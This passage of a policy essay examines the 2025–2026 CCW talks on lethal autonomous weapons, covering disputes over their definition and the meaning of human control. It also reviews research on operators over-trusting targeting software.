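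Brazil suggested adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The chair suggested the wording "and the moment of engagement". Singapore found this impractical because someone who fires a torpedo at a moving ship can't specify exactly when it will hit. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, and Ireland thought that could be a good basis.

The outcome resolved the objection only partly, at best. Neither the main sentence nor the chair's recorded understandings set a point at which a human determination expires. Singapore argued that another paragraph already covered the duration and area of an operation, but that paragraph restricts LAWS, and a system that qualifies for the exception is not classed as LAWS. France's better answer was that IHL still applies to weapons outside the characterization. The commander must still take precautions to protect the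 refugees even if the munitions are not classed as LAWS, but the group's additional safeguards for LAWS would not apply.

### Whether missing definitions held regulation back

The IEEE committee's complaint can be written as an argument with two premises, though the committee did not put it so strictly. People cannot have a substantive discussion of autonomous weapons without shared definitions, and they cannot regulate these weapons without that discussion.

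By 2019 the talks had already undermined the premise that discussion requires an agreed definition. That year, the parties to the CCW endorsed guiding principles that the GGE had developed, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, although they had no agreed definition. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, wrote that the lack of a definition had "hampered" the discussions but noted that states had still agreed on human responsibility for decisions to use force. By December 2025 the GGE had also drafted prohibitions, limits on the area and duration of operations, and measures on testing and accountability, while its description of LAWS was still provisional.

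Many governments did not want to wait for a perfect description. Ireland called it "futile" to seek an exact, watertight one before negotiations, and doubted that the right language existed. Brazil, speaking for itself and 38 other parties, considered the June draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The African Group said negotiators could deal with the remaining differences.

States cannot easily judge how broad a category should be until they know what rule will apply to it. A government might accept a broad description if the rule is a duty to train operators, but reject it if the rule is a ban. Sri Lanka, for example, supported paragraph 25 as a neutral description of all lethal autonomous weapons systems, but wanted a separate and unconditional ban on those that target people.

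The premise about regulation is more plausible, since states are unlikely to agree on rules that they have not discussed. But at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, states could not agree to negotiate a treaty, even though they had already agreed on a description and held three years of detailed talks. A month earlier, seven states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico had proposed negotiating a new protocol in 2027, building on the GGE's report (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

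The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) later reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both were gone, and states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

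The expert group will work on that text until 2028, and its recommendation is meant to address whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Løvold sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported the same outcome: the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

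Russia objected to new rules, not to the description of a LAWS. It had joined the consensus on paragraph 25, and days later it told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. Before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye put on record that paragraph 25 was only descriptive and that the report created no new legal obligations. It added that references to human control did not require constant direct control, and that legal reviews should follow each state's own obligations, since Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

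The deletions on the last day of the September talks were also substantive. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarizes the Washington Post's account that American and Russian diplomats had the group remove requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

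This suggests that the main obstacle to regulation in 2026 was that some powerful states did not want binding rules. The IEEE committee could still be right, because a shared definition could be necessary for regulation without being enough. Little depended on the description, which may be why the group was able to agree on it. If the new instrument becomes binding, governments will have more reason to reopen paragraph 25, and sub-paragraph C leaves room for future understandings.

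Supporters of the September text can reply that it made the new mandate possible. Under the old mandate, the group had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (quoted in CCW, 2025). It must now produce the instrument itself. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report put the work in a stronger position than ever. Austria found the result well below its expectations but still called it a solid basis.

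That is a reasonable argument, but it credits the whole report, and the description is only one paragraph of it. The Review Conference would also have had to decide on the group's future anyway. Paragraph 25 probably helps in a more limited way, because a government that opposes a treaty in the next round of talks on the grounds that definitions are unclear will have to explain why it accepted a description in September 2026.

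## What human control is supposed to mean

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. The group promoted the idea in briefing papers for CCW delegates in 2013 and 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland were early supporters of requiring human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. A fairly detailed account of the phrase already existed when the IEEE committee endorsed it in December 2016.

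Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for delegates meeting in Geneva that April. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes was managing partner of Article 36. They treated "meaningful" as a placeholder because governments still had to work out what kind of control they wanted. Their first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Their second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control either.

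### The elements of control

Roff and Moyes listed four things that human control depends on:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate;
- timely human action, taken while that information is still relevant, and the potential for timely intervention afterwards;
- accountability, so that identifiable people face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

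All four are matters of degree. Roff and Moyes wanted a "sufficient" amount of each and expected governments to negotiate how much that was.

Roff and Moyes argued that a person must make a legal judgment about each attack at the tactical level, where units fight. In their view, a general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks in it just by approving it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human order. They based this on Additional Protocol I, which places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. If armed forces stretched "attack" to cover a week of strikes across a province, the commander would know too little about any one strike to judge it.

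But they conceded that nobody has defined an attack in practical terms, and that one attack can involve several shots at several objects. Their rule therefore excludes a weapon that is given one order and then searches all day only if that search counts as more than one attack.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started from theories of moral responsibility. They treated the weapon, its operators and the organization around them as a single system, and proposed two conditions for it to be under meaningful human control.

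*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. For example, a weapon that fired would not have done so if there had been a good reason not to. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

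Neither condition requires anybody to approve a shot. Conversely, someone can approve every shot without the system meeting either condition.

### Ten seconds to approve a target

Suppose software marks a truck in a drone's video as a rocket launcher and gives the operator ten seconds to approve a strike, and she approves it.

On Roff and Moyes's account, a lot depends on what she knew beforehand. Ten seconds may be enough if she has watched that road for an hour and knows that the software sometimes mistakes crane trucks for launchers. But if this is her fortieth proposal of the hour and she sees only a still image with a red box on it, she lacks accurate information about the context. She then fits the description in their second premise, even though she could have refused.

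Applying the tracking condition means asking what would have happened if there had been children on the truck. If the software does not look for civilians and the operator has no time to, the strike would have gone ahead anyway. The system then fails the condition, even if the truck really was a launcher with nobody else nearby. The tracing condition could still be met through a commander who knew the software's error rate and chose the ten-second limit, because that commander may understand the system well enough even if the operator does not.

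The two accounts differ more over weapons that nobody supervises shot by shot. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship, and reliably avoids firing at airliners, could satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions through its designers and crew. Roff and Moyes could accept it only if the whole engagement counts as one attack, or if someone makes a new judgment for each attack.

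Their account is easier to check than tracking, because an investigator can find out what the operator saw and for how long. Tracking depends on how the system would have behaved in situations that did not occur. Tests and simulations can give some evidence of that, but someone must first decide which reasons are relevant.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central requirement of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is that the design of a weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by its commanders and operators. This requirement does not use the word "control". In the example of the truck, the judgment could be the operator's about that vehicle, or the commander's in the morning that the software was suitable for that road. The word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment is required, who must exercise it and when, and who decides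 whether it was enough.

The United States defended this flexibility in a 2018 working paper for the GGE, arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and every setting. One of its examples was a system that takes over a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot briefly has less control, but the aircraft does what the pilot would want.

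On this view, control is a means of getting lawful and intended results. The American delegate told the GGE on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that control and human judgment are part of complying with IHL but should not be legal standards themselves. He added that weapons have included automated measures of control for decades. Israel also wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than on how people reach it.

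This is a good argument against making a person approve every shot, but a less convincing one for setting no minimum level of human control, because nobody can check the result of an attack until it is over. Pakistan raised this problem in the same debate. If giving effect to human judgment only means acting with care, then a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that the level of control should always be sufficient and that only the measures for achieving it should vary.

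An American official could answer that IHL already supplies the minimum. That answer is consistent, but it means the phrase adds no obligation to existing law. The ICRC takes a position in between. It told the GGE that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but that people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. A commander who sends out a weapon without knowing what it may hit fails this test, however carefully he made the decision.

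### The compromises in Geneva

The GGE's eleven guiding principles of 2019 used the term "human-machine interaction" rather than "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the principles, this interaction could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. Everyone could accept the term because it implies so little that even switching a weapon on and walking away counts as interaction.

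By December 2025, the rolling text from the GGE on LAWS required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined American vocabulary with that of the campaigners. Sweden later said that this was already a compromise for the many states that had wanted meaningful human control. The draft listed measures to give the phrase content. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, and that people could deactivate it in time or it would disable itself.

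The United States still refused to accept "human control". In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected. On 1 September the chair suggested "control and human judgment", explaining that some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control".

Britain, Israel and South Korea welcomed the new word order. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Pakistan feared readers would conclude that a machine could control itself, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to put "human" before both nouns.

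A more practical dispute concerned when people must exercise their judgment. Ireland worried that one decision before activation could stand in for human judgment indefinitely. It proposed that people "must retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript of that afternoon, that an air defence system may have only seconds to act, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant supervision, but that if the law calls for a new judgment at some point, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

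Norway's answer seems right. An interception may be over before anyone needs to reconsider it, but if a drone searches for six hours, its commander's assessment may well be out of date before the search ends.

The report that the group adopted on 4 September keeps the chair's word order. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to in den Bosch's presentation in the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. "Human" therefore qualifies only "judgment", and "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" no longer appear. According to Italy, people may exercise the required control directly or indirectly.

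### What disappeared in the last week

Delegates at the preparatory meeting listed several elements that had been dropped from the draft. The table shows these alongside the requests delegations had made in open session, recorded in the United Nations transcripts of 1, 2 and 3 September.

| Missing from the adopted text | Requests and objections in open session |
|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | The United Arab Emirates questioned the standard required; Britain preferred "explainability" to "traceable" |
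| Human authorization of material changes to mission parameters | Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL; Türkiye wanted the rule to apply only during operations; the United States doubted that it was always necessary |
| Ethical considerations | Israel asked to remove the passage that included them |
| Limits on making and transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | The chair removed them because unnamed delegations rejected the word "shall" |
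| The ban on using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | No clear request |
| Legal reviews after modifications | The United States said afterwards that the group had needed more time |

These requests do not prove who insisted on each deletion, because the chair moved the paragraphs on control into informal sessions. The Washington Post reported American and Russian pressure over predictability and reliability, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reported that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

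The loss of predictability and reliability matters most for the meaning of control, since they came first on Roff and Moyes's list. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called such requirements "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". An operator cannot anticipate the effects of a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict, however much time she has to approve its targets.

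The ICRC welcomed the adopted text's affirmation that people must retain control and judgment, but called its lack of specific operational guidance "a missed opportunity". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text understated the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open issues.

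Russia also called human control important for complying with IHL, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Russia and the ICRC can therefore both support "control" while disagreeing about whether anyone outside a government may judge its control inadequate. Türkiye argued that state practice is still forming, so human control is not a rule of customary law. Later that week, in its statement before adoption, it ruled out any new legal obligations.

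### How much a human approval is worth

People sometimes defer to a machine when they should not, a tendency known as *automation bias*. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested it with simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then classified one from memory with the mark removed. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

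The robot's answers were random, but participants still reversed their own answer about 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another when the robot's differed. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%.

In a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to a targeting program could therefore make an operator more likely to trust it too much than no introduction would.

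Neither study tested trained crews in combat, and real targeting software should do better than chance. But crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report.

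As a rough calculation, suppose an operator must approve a program's proposals, 5 in every 100 are wrong, and she behaves like Holbrook's participants. Judging alone, she would notice about 70% of the errors, but she defers to the program in two-thirds of disagreements, so she stops only about one of the five. She also rejects nine or ten correct proposals, so there would be fewer errors overall without her.

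The figures are only an illustration, and killing a civilian is far worse than missing a launcher. Still, based on these figures, telling operators to be more sceptical does not seem to be enough. A human check is useful mainly when the person has information that the software lacks, such as footage from a second camera or a report from troops nearby, and has time to use it. If a definition of control can be satisfied by pressing a button, it does not require the operator to have that information or the time to use it.

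### Should the term stay open?

Leaving the term open has made agreement possible. The United States would not accept "human control", and Ireland would not accept a text that let judgment end after activation, yet both joined the consensus in September. Weapons also differ too much for one numerical standard. A ten-minute waiting period before each shot would suit a drone hunting trucks but would make a ship's defences useless.

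If a government may decide for itself what "control" involves, nobody can show that it has violated a requirement to maintain it. The government can say that an operator reviewing the fortieth target marked on her screen is exercising control, and an investigator has no standard for judging that claim.

States could require commanders to record the same information for each use of a weapon without prescribing specific limits. The record could include the permitted area, duration and types of target, the known error rates, what the operator can see and how much time the operator has. The limits would differ between a ship's gun and a drone, but an investigator could compare them with what happened. Several of these items come from the rolling text, whose measures set no specific thresholds, as the ICRC pointed out.

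Türkiye said that a cap on the number of engagements is impractical for operations with many weapons acting together, and Italy feared that armies would respond by fielding more weapons, each with its own cap. Both objections to a cap are reasonable, but neither applies to recording how long an operator had to decide or what she could see. Armed forces would probably keep such records secret, so outsiders could seldom check them, but military investigators could use them after a strike on the wrong target.
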